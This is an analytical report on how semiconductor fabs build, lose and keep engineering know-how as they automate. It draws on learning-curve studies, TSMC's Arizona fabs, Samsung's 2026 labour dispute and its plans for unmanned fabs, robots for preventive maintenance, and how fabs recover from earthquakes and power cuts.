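Diagnosis then depends on a contract, a network connection and another company's staff. A fault can also be hard for either firm to diagnose alone, because the supplier understands the tool, while the chipmaker understands the process that runs on it and usually guards its recipes closely. If the trenches are shallow because of an earlier production step, the supplier's model may correctly show no fault in the tool. Warehouse operators depend on their technology providers in a similar way.

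Even the strongest chipmaker relies on nearby outside help. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that Cliff Hou, a senior executive at TSMC, attributes the company's success to a "one-hour" network of suppliers in Taiwan, from which it can get anything it needs within an hour. Part of a Taiwanese fab's ability to intervene therefore depends on other companies nearby.

An engineer who lacks only the data or the password may still know how to diagnose the tool, and the two firms can give her access faster than they can train someone new. But if she goes ten years without practice, access alone won't let her diagnose the tool.

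### How chip fabs learn

Economists use "learning by doing" to mean that a producer gets better at making something as it makes more of it. In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery (1998) found that improvement in their data came from deliberate work to raise yield. This suggests that a fab would not keep learning just by keeping its machines running.

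Hatch and Mowery modelled how quickly defects fell after each new process entered production. They used records of defect density, the number of defects per square centimetre of wafer, from fabs around the world that took part in a study at the University of California, Berkeley, and made memory, logic and custom chips. Appleyard and colleagues, summarising an earlier version of the analysis, report that fabs learned faster when they put more engineering effort into experiments and organised problem-solving. Introducing a new process slowed improvement on older ones because it drew engineers away from them.

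Companies also lost knowledge when they moved a process from the development site to the factory. Hatch and Mowery explain that some of what engineers learn during development applies only at the site where they learned it. Fabs did better when the company had a dedicated development facility, when that facility was near the factory, and when both had identical equipment. Intel made such duplication a company policy, "Copy Exactly", after its factories had each gone through the same learning separately. Identical equipment reduces the local knowledge a new site needs, and nearness helps too, probably because people can walk over and ask questions.

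Slow learning is expensive because failed chips cost as much to make as good ones. If each chip costs *w* to make and a share *y* of them work, each good chip costs *w* / *y*, so losing 20% of the chips raises the cost of the rest by 25%. Appleyard and colleagues applied this to eight processes for making 4-megabit memory chips, assuming a cost of $1,000 per wafer, or about $15 per chip before losses. One early producer with poor yields paid almost $14 more per good chip than the best producer at that stage. In the worst case, the gap briefly exceeded $1,400. Costs converged over time but still differed after three years.

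Memory prices fell so fast that entering the market late cost these producers even more than starting with poor yields. They had good reason to begin production before they fully understood a process, and to rely on engineers to work out the rest on the factory floor. The prices are from the 1990s, but any fab racing to bring out a new chip faces the same choice.

Whether those engineers stay also matters. Hatch and Dyer (2004), in *Human capital and learning as a source of sustainable competitive advantage*, found that chipmakers that selected staff carefully and trained them learned faster. Firms with high turnover performed worse, as did firms that hired people with experience elsewhere in the industry. The result for outside hires is more surprising, because a veteran from another chipmaker already knows a great deal about etching. It suggests that much of the valuable knowledge is specific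 to a fab's own tools and practices.

These relationships are statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may be small. They also may not be causal. A badly run fab may both learn slowly and drive its engineers away, and a fab in trouble may be the most eager to hire veterans. The two studies are still consistent with each other, because engineers who learn deliberately on particular equipment take some of that knowledge with them when they leave.

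### How fast Lockheed's experience disappeared

Organisations lose know-how as people leave, change jobs or forget, which economists call organisational forgetting. This loss is hard to measure in a factory with steady output, because new learning hides it. It is much easier to see in Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner, because output swung between four and 42 planes a year.

Lockheed built 250 of these planes between 1970 and 1984 and recorded the direct labour that went into each. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) covers the 238 planes with complete data. At first the hours per plane fell along a normal learning curve, and the 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose, even though Lockheed had by then built more of the planes.

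Benkard's explanation was that experience fades unless production renews it. In the model, experience in month *t* is

*E*ₜ = *δE*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ₋₁,

where *q* is the number of planes built in a month and *δ* is the share of earlier experience that survives from one month to the next. The labour needed for a plane falls as *E* rises, by about 35% for each doubling. The best estimate of *δ* was 0.96. That sounds high, but 0.96 multiplied by itself 12 times is 0.61, so Lockheed lost 39% of its stock of experience in a year unless new production replaced it. At that rate half is gone after 17 months. If Lockheed had stopped production for a year, these estimates imply that the next plane would have needed about 36% more labour than the last one before the stop.

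Allowing for forgetting explained more than three-quarters of the variation that the ordinary learning curve did not. Benkard also tested whether a 1977 strike, input prices or the cost of speeding up the line explained the rise, and none did. The introduction of a new version of the plane, with a shorter fuselage, explained part of it. Only about 70% of experience carried over to the new version, although the two were similar and built in the same plants, so the first new plane took around 25% more labour than an old one would have.

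Turnover was probably the main cause. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often could not get the same people back. Under the union contract, senior workers could also take junior workers' jobs, and a single vacancy could put as many as ten people into different positions. The effects of these moves can't be separated from individual forgetting in Benkard's data, but some tasks came up so rarely that workers may well have also forgotten how to do them.

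Lockheed's 39% figure does not apply directly to a fab. Aircraft workers learn mainly by repeating tasks, whereas in chipmaking, as Benkard points out, most learning consists of engineers fine-tuning the process. Once they find a better etch time, it is stored in the recipe and no longer depends on their memory. When Benkard wrote, researchers had documented organisational forgetting only in aircraft, ships and service franchises. All three used a lot of labour and had fairly high turnover, and Benkard doubted that forgetting mattered everywhere. The figure is a better guide to what fab staff still know from experience, such as when to distrust an instrument, although nobody appears to have measured how fast fabs lose this knowledge.

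### TSMC's Arizona fabs as a test

If recipes and software contained everything needed to run a fab, a chipmaker could send them abroad, hire local staff and get the same yield. TSMC's fabs in Phoenix, Arizona, are close to a test of this. The company already had a working 4-nanometre process in Taiwan and set out to run it where there were far fewer experienced people.

TSMC's first Arizona fab began making trial wafers in April 2024. That October, the company's chief executive, C.C. Wei, reported "a very good yield", according to Fortune (2024). The same month, Rick Cassidy, who ran the Arizona business, said the early yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan.

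Patel and colleagues give two reasons to be cautious about that lead. TSMC had been running the process in volume in Taiwan for more than two years and had already tuned it. The Arizona fab also began mostly with small chips of around 100 square millimetres, while a fab in Tainan was making Nvidia processors of almost 800.

Chip size affects yield because a bigger chip is more likely to contain a defect. In a standard simple model, defects fall at random, and the share of good chips is e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the chip's area. With one defect per ten square centimetres, a 100-square-millimetre chip yields 90% and an 800-square-millimetre chip yields 45%. Two equally clean fabs could report yields 45 points apart. Unless Cassidy was comparing the same chips, a four-point lead is weak evidence that one fab had better engineers.

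Later reports are favourable but more modest. Wang and Kuo report in *Packaging and testing cluster expected to emerge as TSMC Arizona GigaFab expands* that in January 2026 Wei described the Arizona fabs' key measures as approaching the level of TSMC's advanced production in Taiwan. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that by July the first fab was increasing its output and contributing to profits, and TSMC planned to start moving tools into the second in the last quarter of the year. TSMC has an interest in presenting the project well, but a fab failing to make good chips could hardly have got this far.

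However, people from Taiwan came to Arizona along with the process. The writer Dan Wang visited the site in October 2026, two and a half years after the first trial wafers, and described Taiwanese engineers training American workers there. His account appears in Six Colors' *TSMC factories rise in the Arizona desert* (2026). TSMC also brought its long-standing construction partners from Taiwan. Patel and colleagues suggest that another fab in the United Arab Emirates might have slowed the Arizona project, because only a limited number of Taiwanese engineers are available to start up plants abroad.

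Arizona therefore shows that a codified process can be transferred well when experienced people go with it, but not how the process would have done without them. TSMC had every recipe and still sent engineers, which suggests it did not think the recipes were enough. Some of the engineers may just have filled jobs for which TSMC could not find local candidates, which would make them evidence of a labour shortage more than of tacit knowledge.

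Local training has grown in the meantime. Arizona State University runs a programme with TSMC whose graduates are ready to start work in the industry, according to AZ Big Media's *ASU-TSMC program propels semiconductor careers* (2026). ABC News' *Community colleges rush to expand semiconductor training* (2026) reports that community colleges offer a free three-month course that leads to job interviews. Such courses can teach cleanroom practice and how the tools work, but Hatch and Dyer's results suggest that engineers gain much of their value later, by working on the fab's own equipment.

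The first fab's full production slipped from 2024 to 2025, but this is weak evidence about chipmaking skill because Fortune attributes the delay to labour issues in a period when TSMC was in dispute with construction unions. Cheng (2026), in *Rebuilding the American edge*, writes of restoring "long-lost technical expertise". That loss was national and followed the move of advanced production to Asia, so it does not show that automation made any American engineer less able.

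TSMC's earlier American fab went much worse. TSMC set up WaferTech in Washington State with three customers in 1996, and TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, later recalled problems with costs, people and culture. Patel and colleagues report that operations took four years to stabilize under an executive from Taiwan, and that profit margins stayed 20–25% below those on identical products made in Taiwan. Margins depend on wages and prices as well as skill, but TSMC would probably have needed less time to stabilize operations if its documents had contained all the knowledge needed to run a fab.

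### What stored knowledge preserves and what it leaves out

Once somebody understands a fault, software usually preserves that knowledge better than people's memory does. People's trained accuracy fades within months without practice, while a control rule is the same after ten years. The rule also remains when employees leave. McKinsey's *New tactics for new talent* reports that 53% of surveyed electronics and semiconductor employees in 2023 were at least somewhat likely to leave within three to six months, up from 40% in 2021. Far fewer people leave than say they might, but a fab that kept its know-how only in employees' heads would be taking a serious risk. Software can also hold more than anyone ever remembered, such as every pressure reading from every wafer since the tool arrived.

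Some old know-how may not be worth keeping. Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, found that chipmakers with experience of one generation of technology were more likely to adopt the next, but found no such link between adoption and experience with older generations. However, adopting a new process is a different task from repairing an old one, and many fabs still run old tools.

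The same result is a reason not to rely on stored knowledge alone. If experience goes out of date in a generation or two, someone has to keep replacing it, and Hatch and Mowery found that this takes engineers who run experiments and work out why wafers fail. A fab benefits from having both the stored knowledge and the engineers. If it does without the engineers because it has the stored knowledge, it will run well only until the process changes.

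Stored know-how helps least when a fault has a familiar symptom but an unfamiliar cause, as with the faulty measuring instrument, or when something changes that everybody had taken for granted. The second happened at TSMC's fab in Phoenix, which relies on the gas company Linde, whereas TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan. In 2025 an outage at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the fab, and TSMC had to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars, Patel and colleagues report. A recipe specifies which gas to use and how much, but it works only if the gas is pure. No adjustment to the etch time would have saved those wafers. The people on site needed to suspect the supply, stop the tools and reach the right person at Linde. TSMC has not published the details, so outsiders can't judge how quickly they did this.

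If an attack or a crash takes down the control software, the current settings may be lost too. Suppose residue has slowed the etch tool and the controller has gradually raised the etch time from 60 seconds to 66. An engineer who restarts the tool from the original printed recipe will etch for only 60 seconds, leaving trenches about 273 nanometres deep instead of 300.

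## The work left to people in automated fabs

A fab can store an etch tool's recipe in software, but someone still has to open the chamber and clean it. Fabs have automated much of the surrounding work since the 1990s. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who visited chip plants in the mid-1990s, found line workers taking on harder work as automation spread.

### Two fabs that trained operators to maintain equipment

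*The Role of Skill Upgrading in Manufacturing Performance* (Appleyard, 1997) compared 15 of the 16 fabs in the Berkeley sample and described two in detail, under the pseudonyms Jfab (in Japan) and USfab (in the United States).

Jfab was much more automated than USfab. Machines carried wafers between areas of the fab and within a few areas. Operators scanned bar codes for themselves, the tool and the lot, and the computer then usually loaded the recipe. At USfab, people did most of the wafer handling and entered most recipes, which made broken and wrongly processed wafers more likely.

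Operators at both fabs did work that American fabs usually gave to technicians. A Jfab manager estimated that the fab did 95% of its equipment maintenance without calling in the supplier. At USfab, line workers did 90% of the basic preventive maintenance, such as daily checks and chamber cleaning. Appleyard scored each fab on the amount and complexity of the maintenance its operators did, and Jfab and USfab both ranked in the top three. Managers at both thought that suppliers' service contracts were expensive and that their own people did better work. Jfab's managers complained that they had to teach suppliers' employees about the suppliers' own machines.

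At Jfab, every machine had a "key man" on each shift, an experienced operator who knew it better than anyone else. Equipment engineers trained the key men for three to 12 months and certified them, and the key men then taught the other operators on the job. They mattered most at night, when engineers were generally not in the fab. In each area, another senior operator, the "leader", decided which lots to process first. So people on every shift at Jfab practised the sequencing that dispatching software does in a modern fab.

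Jfab's operators also wrote down the state of their equipment every 15 minutes, although the computer already recorded it. Appleyard thought this kept them in close contact with the process and provided a check on the electronic record. Bainbridge had doubted that logs do much good, and Appleyard did not test which view was right.

USfab relied more on classroom teaching. It merged its operators and technicians into one occupation, arranged courses with a local community college, and gave operators two to four hours off each working day to attend them. More than 150 employees completed each of the two programmes. But corporate trainers with little experience of the factory floor did most of the classroom teaching. A few workers also said they had been promised a job split evenly between production and maintenance but three years later still spent nearly 99% of their time on production, which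 left them little chance to practise maintenance.

The two fabs performed very differently. Appleyard ranked the 15 fabs on five measures:

- the throughput of steppers, the machines that print circuit patterns on wafers
- the time a wafer took to get through the fab
- labour productivity
- line yield, the share of wafers that survived the whole process
- defect density

Jfab ranked fourth or better on all five measures, while USfab ranked tenth or lower on three. Maintenance by operators cannot explain this gap, because both fabs relied on it heavily. Jfab was newer and was in a stable period. USfab was reorganising, changing its wafer size and introducing four new processes. Its engineers spent about 80% of their time on urgent problems.

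Across the sample, fabs whose operators did more maintenance had better line yield, but Appleyard reports no such link for the other four measures. Process engineers' work seemed to matter more. Fabs did better on four of the five measures when their engineers made heavy use of statistical process control, which compares measurements with set limits to catch a process going wrong. Jfab's engineers ranked at the top for using it and USfab's near the bottom. With only 15 fabs, a few unusual plants could have produced any of these correlations.

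Appleyard concluded that automation had not led to a "dumbing down" of the operator's job, and that some operators at both fabs were effectively junior engineers. The study is good evidence that an automated fab can give operators more skilled work, but weaker evidence that automation caused the change, since USfab pursued the same policy with far less automation. Both fabs were among those in the sample most determined to train their operators, so the average fab probably did less. Appleyard compared jobs and training but did not test what individual operators could do before and after.

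### Operator jobs after 300 mm automation

The move to 300 mm wafers changed the job again. *Caution urged for people-less fabs*, a Semiconductor Digest editorial from before the first 300 mm fabs opened, describes staff in cleanroom suits carrying boxes of 200 mm wafers from tool to tool. In 300 mm fabs, overhead vehicles took over this work. Samsung's P1 fab in Pyeongtaek, South Korea, has about 1,850 of them, according to Kim's *OHT Moving Wafers Along Ceiling Rails*. Operators also lost most of their work loading tools and choosing recipes.

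In 2002, an Arizona training centre called MATEC tried to predict what technicians in automated fabs would need to know. No fully automated, high-volume 300 mm fab existed yet, so MATEC surveyed 48 experts from 14 companies. MATEC's *Skill Standards for Technicians in the Highly Automated Manufacturing Environment* describes technicians as "system monitors" who were no longer machine operators. It also includes Intel's plan for a "lights out" factory, in which people would change the operating rules, mark certain lots for special handling, watch for failures and safety problems, and do maintenance. The experts rated responding to abnormal equipment or processes at 3.6 out of 4 for importance, and operating the scheduling system at 2.7. MATEC warned that manufacturing execution systems often crashed, so technicians would need to understand the flow of lots well enough to help sort it out.

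*Semiconductor Fabs III*, an engineer's account of fab work, suggests that the forecast was broadly right. Before a lot goes to a furnace, software checks that the furnace is free, its settings are correct and its recent test wafers were good. If a later measurement looks wrong, a well-automated fab remeasures the lot automatically, while in a less automated one the lot waits for a person to do it. The engineer, who does not work in an advanced fab and is partly guessing about those, describes a similar division of labour, in which software runs the normal case and people handle some of the exceptions.

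Karsten and Koslosky (2026), in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, report that scientists and engineers make up 39% of the country's chip fabrication workforce. In their sample of 3,441 job advertisements from January 2023 to April 2025, engineering jobs were the most common, followed by jobs for technicians and software developers. Advertisements show whom employers want to hire, which can differ from whom they already employ.

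When a fab removes its least skilled jobs, the average skill of its workforce rises even if nobody learns anything. So a workforce full of engineers does not show that automation made anyone more skilled. Automation may also have removed a way of becoming skilled. Jfab's operators started with material handling and could advance to maintenance and process control, and the best became key men and leaders. A 300 mm fab has little material handling for beginners, and software now does most of the leader's job. Nobody appears to have repeated the Berkeley study in such fabs, so it is unknown whether their technicians are better or worse at diagnosing tool faults than Jfab's key men were.

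### The night shift at Samsung

A pay dispute in 2026 gave a rare view of what happens to a modern fab when many of its workers stay away. On 23 April, about 40,000 Samsung Electronics workers, by their unions' count, rallied at the Pyeongtaek chip complex to demand larger bonuses. *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (Jin, 2026) reports that many of them then skipped the night shift, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The unions said that output during the shift fell by 18.4% in the memory fabs and by 58.1% in the foundry fabs, which make chips to other companies' designs. Samsung declined to comment, so the figures come only from the unions, which had an interest in showing how much their members mattered.

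The unions call the measure "moving", according to *Samsung strike could shake trust in chip supply chain, economist warns* (Jie, 2026). Fabs commonly count "moves", the number of wafers that complete a process step, so this is probably what fell. If so, the foundry fabs completed 58% fewer steps that night but did not necessarily lose 58% of a night's chips, because most lots can wait a few hours and go through later if the tools have spare capacity. The published figures also lack a baseline, such as the previous night or a monthly average.

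Asia Economy's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%* gives the fall on each production line.

| Site | Memory lines | Foundry lines |
|---|---|---|
| Giheung | – | S1: 74.3% |
| Hwaseong | 15: 33.1%; 16: 11.3%; 17: 13.1% | S3: 67.8% |
| Pyeongtaek | P1D: 23.1%; P1F: 10.0%; P2D: 24.6%; P2F: 3.2%; P3D: 11.0% | S5: 42.7% |

Even the least affected foundry line lost more than the worst affected memory line, so the gap is unlikely to be chance variation between lines. Asia Economy attributes it partly to automation. Memory fabs make large volumes of a few standard products and run with little help once a line is stable, whereas a foundry may make hundreds of different products at once and needs skilled people at various steps. This is plausible because more products mean more unfamiliar results, which put more lots on hold until somebody decides what to do with them. An engineer at USfab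 complained of spending all day on such lots.

The product may matter even where the degree of automation is the same. Two of the Pyeongtaek memory lines, P1D and P1F, appear to share a building, and the final letters probably stand for DRAM and flash memory. P1D lost 23.1% and P1F lost 10.0%. The gap between P2D and P2F was even wider.

Different absence rates could also explain much of the gap, but the unions did not publish how many people were missing from each line. The rally's attendance of 40,000 cannot be used to estimate this, since Samsung runs three shifts and many of those people were not due to work that night. A simple model treats the fall in output as the share of staff who were absent multiplied by the share of output that depended on them. If 70% of staff were absent in both divisions, then 83% of foundry output and 26% of memory output depended on them. If instead 90% were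 absent from the foundry lines and 30% from the memory lines, the shares would be 65% and 61%. The published figures are therefore consistent with either a large difference in dependence on people or almost none.

Managers may also have moved the remaining staff to the most valuable work. *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung's memory chip plants* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Samsung had already sold its entire 2026 output of HBM4, a type of memory for AI processors. So the company had good reason to protect its memory lines, though there is no evidence of what managers did that night.

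The age of a line could matter too, because older tools may need more attention and older buildings may have less automated transport. In 2024 Samsung was still automating the movement of wafer boxes on Line 6 at Giheung, according to Asia Economy's *Samsung Electronics Declares 'Safety Principles' for Musculoskeletal Disorder Prevention*. The unions' figures don't cover that line, but the foundry line that lost the most output is also at Giheung. The foundry line in Pyeongtaek, where the rally took place, lost the least of the three, so distance from the rally does not explain the pattern.

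If the figures are roughly right, Samsung's fabs still depended heavily on people for routine production. They aren't evidence that anyone had lost a skill, because the missing workers could presumably do their jobs as well as ever, and output fell because they weren't there. The night also didn't test manual mode, since the automation was working and the people were absent. Eight hours is too short to show the effect of missed maintenance, which would appear over weeks as tools drifted and failed.

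### How many people a fab needs to stay safe

The unions planned a much longer strike of 18 days, starting on 21 May. Samsung asked a court to limit it, so both sides had to argue about how many people a fab needs just to avoid damage.

South Korean law requires workers to keep doing "security work" during a strike, which includes preventing damage to equipment and spoilage of materials and products. On 18 May, the Suwon District Court ruled that this covered protecting wafers. Asia Economy's *Court Partially Grants Samsung Electronics' Injunction to Prohibit Industrial Action* reports that the unions also had to keep normal staffing for disaster prevention, exhaust and drainage systems. The court also barred one of the two unions in the case from occupying key facilities, and set a fine of 100 million won (about $68,000) per union for each day of violation.

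The court did not say how many people normal staffing required. *‘Maintain normal levels’ in court ruling* (Kim, 2026) reports that Samsung had asked for about 7,000, or 9% of the roughly 78,000 people in its chip division. The order defined normal staffing as the level on ordinary weekdays "or weekends/holidays", and the unions took this to mean they could provide fewer. *"Maintain Normal Staffing," Court Rules, but Union Vows to Push Ahead* (Financial News, 2026) quotes lawyers who disagreed about whether the unions had read the order correctly.

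Samsung also prepared by starting fewer wafers. Gioino reports that a wafer scrapped mid-process costs $20,000, so having fewer in the fab would reduce the loss if production stopped.

Nobody found out whether 7,000 people were enough, because Samsung and the unions reached a tentative deal, mediated by the labour minister, on 20 May, hours before the strike was due to start (Jin, 2026, *Samsung's unionised workers in South Korea approve pay deal*). Members approved the deal a week later with 73.7% of the vote, and it set aside 10.5% of the chip division's operating profit for special bonuses (Quartz, 2026).

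Samsung had a reason to ask for a high number and the unions to argue for a low one, since everyone on the list would have had to keep working. Neither side argued that the fabs would be safe unstaffed. The 7,000 were also meant to protect people, equipment and wafers. Running the fabs at normal output, or restarting them after a full stop, would take more people or different ones.

### Why preventive maintenance is still manual

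When people leave a fab, some of the work that stops is preventive maintenance, which means cleaning, calibrating and replacing parts of tools on a schedule before they fail. The schedule often comes from a simple calculation. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Using Predictive Maintenance To Boost IC Manufacturing Efficiency*, an expert named Pannese gives the example of a robot arm that moves wafers inside a vacuum chamber. Its maker rates it for 11 million cycles, and it makes 86,000 moves a day, so it would reach its limit after about 127 days. The fab services it every 90 days to be safe.

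Pannese estimates that taking the tool down costs around $21 million, the value of a day's work at 300 wafers an hour, or 7,200 wafers worth $3,000 each. This assumes every delayed wafer is lost, so it is probably too high for most tools, but it explains why fabs would pay for sensors that let them service the arm three times a year instead of four.

Those sensors can tell a fab when to do the work, but a person still does it. The trade association SEMI published a white paper on the problem in 2026. Its Korean working group on autonomous fabs wrote it, using a 2025 industry survey and interviews, according to SEMI's *Smart Manufacturing Initiative*. Shim, in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*, summarises the obstacles:

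- Tool makers have not designed their equipment for robots to work on.
- More than 97% of the logistics for parts is unsuited to robotic handling, so even if a robot could fit a new part, a person would usually have to bring it and unpack it.
- Manufacturers define their data differently, which makes it hard to write one maintenance program for tools from several suppliers.
- Software that predicts a failure does not automatically set the maintenance in motion.

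The white paper found broad agreement that the industry needs common standards, but an average gap of more than eight years between recognising this and putting it into practice. Shim writes that the remaining challenge is interoperability, not technology. SEMI develops standards, so it has a reason to see the problem that way. The Samsung engineer who said that robots struggle to fit an O-ring, however, was describing a technical limit. Both may be right, because a tool with simpler seals and fasteners would need a less dexterous robot.

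Much maintenance also involves judgement. *Semiconductor Fabs III* gives an example of the notes a technician might leave after repairing a faulty lift. The technician takes out several parts and finds one that sticks at the end of its travel, on the same side of the lift as the problem. Two similar parts look fine, but the technician replaces them as well because the machine is already open. A robot that could do all the physical work would still need some way to make those decisions. Semiconductor Engineering's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs*, which carries the white paper's abstract, calls current maintenance "experience-based" and increasingly unsustainable.

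Fabs have good reasons to remove people from this work. A person who opens a chamber can contaminate it, two technicians may do the same job slightly differently, and some tools contain hazardous materials.

### Plans for fabs without people

Samsung wants to go furthest. Jeong (2022), in *Samsung Elec. plans unmanned factories on manpower shortage*, reports that the company set up a task force that year to make its main plants unmanned by as early as 2030. An official explained that South Korea's shrinking population would leave too few workers. An unmanned fab would have no people on the production floor, even for maintenance. Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, presents the aim as a response to the pay dispute. The dispute may have made the aim more attractive, but Samsung had adopted it four years earlier.

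In March 2026, Samsung (2026) announced that it would convert all its manufacturing to "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030, using AI at every stage from incoming materials to final shipment. This goal is broader, and a factory could meet it while still employing technicians.

Samsung has already built one part of the plan, the Data Sharing Eco Platform, which gives suppliers data from its production lines in real time. Saleem reports that about 60 partners had joined by June 2026, most of them equipment suppliers. When a tool broke down, a supplier used to have to send a technician to the fab to find out why, but it can now diagnose the fault remotely. Samsung also plans to train AI on the pooled data to improve yield and catch defects.

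The platform could speed up repairs, but it reverses the policy of the two Berkeley fabs, which brought maintenance in-house. Jfab's operators came to know the machines better than the suppliers' staff did. If suppliers make most of the diagnoses, Samsung's technicians will get less practice at diagnosis. They might also learn from the suppliers' findings, if they see how the supplier reached them and not just a part number.

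Samsung's fab robots are at an earlier stage. *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026) reported in September that preventive maintenance would probably be the first target. On 26 November, *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (이, 2026), in the newspaper ETNews, reported that Samsung would choose outside robot companies by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and start putting robots in its fabs in 2028. The article lists equipment maintenance, parts supply and facility management as work that people still do.

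A separate Samsung office is developing a humanoid robot for precise factory work. The office showed the robot to the company's board on 26 November and plans to unveil it in January 2027, according to Kim (2026), in *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027*.

*Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the three rivals, among the largest memory makers, are working on a common charging standard for mobile robots in fabs. Such a standard would let robots from different makers share chargers. The companies are still settling how to charge the robots, which suggests that unmanned fabs are some way off.

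The standards for maintenance itself are just as new. A SEMI committee in Japan approved work on a guide to communications for maintenance robots only in June 2026. The committee aims to approve the guide itself on 15 December, according to SEMI's *Guide for Maintenance Robot Communications* (2026). The guide is meant to prepare for more detailed standards. SEMI's Korean group is starting with robots that carry parts and aims to move on to fully automated maintenance, according to SEMI's *Introducing the Korea Autonomous Fab Working Group*.

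| System | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Overhead wafer transport | Standard in 300 mm fabs |
| Robots that do inspection rounds | In use in some fabs |
| Samsung's data-sharing platform | Running, with about 60 partners by June |
| Samsung's unmanned packaging line | Running, but it packages finished chips and does not process wafers |
| Robots that do preventive maintenance | Isolated pilot projects |
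| Samsung's maintenance robots | Choosing partners; first use planned for 2028 |
| Samsung's humanoid robot | Shown to the board; public unveiling planned for January 2027 |
| Common charging standard | Reportedly under discussion |
| Samsung's unmanned wafer fabs | Aim for 2030 |

Samsung's packaging line is the closest thing to a working example of unmanned production. Tsai and Lin report in *Samsung automating semiconductor packaging, doubling efficiency* that it cut manufacturing labour by 85% and equipment failures by 90%. The "labor-free" line therefore still needs some labour, and packaging involves far fewer steps than making the chip. In wafer fabs, maintenance automation is still limited to isolated pilots, according to SEMICON Korea's *Advancing Autonomous Fabs*. Samsung plans to start using maintenance robots in 2028, which would leave about two years to reach an unmanned fab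 by 2030. Robots may well take over many individual tasks by then, but a wafer fab with no maintenance staff looks unlikely.

### Maintenance as practice

Fab technicians now get much of their hands-on practice from preventive maintenance. When they service a healthy tool, they learn what its parts and the inside of a normal chamber look like and how tightly the parts fit, which helps when the tool breaks. Operators at Jfab learned their machines in much the same way.

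Some robots give maintenance teams more practice at repairs. Semiconductor Engineering quotes a manager at the robot maker Boston Dynamics who says that inspection robots save these teams time looking for problems, leaving more time for repairs. Robots that do the maintenance would reduce that practice.

Suppose a technician looks after ten tools, each of which needs service four times a year and breaks down once every two years. The technician opens a tool 45 times a year, or about once every eight days. If robots take over the planned service, only the five breakdowns are left, and the technician opens a tool about once every ten weeks. Those five are also the hardest jobs, because the cause of the fault is unknown at the start. If better maintenance then halves the number of breakdowns, the fab runs better on most days, but the technician goes about 21 weeks between repairs and is less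 practised when a tool does fail.

These numbers are invented, and the effect could be smaller. The fab might employ fewer technicians and give each one more tools, so that each still opened tools as often as before. But it would then have fewer people to call on when many tools fail at once, as happens when [a fab loses power](#).

It will be hard to tell afterwards whether technicians have lost skill unless someone records how well they diagnose and repair tools today. Under Samsung's timetable, there is time until 2028 to do this.

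## How chip fabs recover from shutdowns

An earthquake, a power cut or a computer virus can stop hundreds of a fab's tools within minutes. Staff then have to bring the tools back, so these shutdowns are the best public evidence of whether staff in highly automated fabs can still repair what they supervise. The Samsung walkout is weaker evidence of this because the machines were working and the staff were absent.

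### Why a stopped fab cannot simply start again

Wafers can spoil while they wait. After cleaning, bare silicon grows a thin layer of oxide in air, so a batch may have only a few hours to reach the furnace. Engineers set similar time limits at many points in the process. A batch that exceeds one may need a second clean or may have to be scrapped. Wafers caught inside a tool when it stops are often harder to save, because engineers can't be sure how much of the etch or heat treatment they received.

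Even a short stop can be expensive because a fab has so many wafers in process at once. *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism* (Matsuo, 2015) gives a production time of about two months for the Japanese chipmaker Renesas. A fab that started 1,000 wafers a day and took 60 days to finish each one would have 60,000 in process. If a stop ruined 5% of them, the fab would lose 3,000 wafers, or three days' output, even if every tool were running again within an hour.

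The tools and the building deteriorate too. Many tools process wafers in a vacuum, and if air gets into a chamber, moisture sticks to the walls and the pumps may need hours to remove it. Furnaces cool down, and their quartz tubes and wafer racks break easily in an earthquake. Fans push air through filters in the cleanroom ceiling to carry dust away from the wafers, and when the fans stop, the dust settles. Engineers must requalify even undamaged tools by processing test wafers and checking the results before they resume production.

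In June 2019 the power failed for about 13 minutes around Yokkaichi, Japan, where Toshiba Memory (now Kioxia) and Western Digital share flash memory fabs. Western Digital told investors that it would lose about six exabytes (six million terabytes) of memory and that it did not expect the fabs to be back to normal until mid-July.

### The order of a restart

Toshiba's chip division has published an unusually full account of how three of its plants recovered from earthquakes. Toshiba (2025) describes the repair of buildings, utilities and tools. Together with ordinary fab practice, its account gives roughly this order:

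1. Staff leave the cleanroom, and safety systems shut off hazardous gases. At TSMC, staff stay out until central monitoring shows that no chemicals have leaked, according to *TSMC Demonstrates Exceptional Resilience Following Earthquake*.
2. Structural engineers and facilities staff inspect the building, and the plant's managers decide what to repair first.
3. Facilities engineers restore the utilities. At Toshiba's Iwate plant in 2011, power returned after two days, and engineers then restarted wastewater treatment, steam, air conditioning and gas in sequence.
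4. Contractors repair the ducts that carry hazardous fumes away from the tools.
5. Facilities staff and cleaners make the air clean again, which can mean replacing the ceiling filters.
6. Equipment technicians, often with engineers from the tool makers, replace broken parts, realign whatever has shifted, and restore vacuum and temperature.
7. Process engineers requalify each tool.
8. Process engineers and production planners decide which waiting lots to continue, clean again or scrap, and the dispatching software starts sending work to the tools.

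Some of these steps overlap, and the slowest one differs from disaster to disaster. At Iwate, damage to ducts and tools kept the plant below its earlier operating rate for 80 days. At Toshiba's Oita plant in 2022, the utilities were back within a day and most tools within about two weeks, but recovery still took 36 days because technicians had to wait for quartz parts. At the Kaga plant in 2024, duct repairs took 21 days and delayed work on the tools, and full recovery took 35 days.

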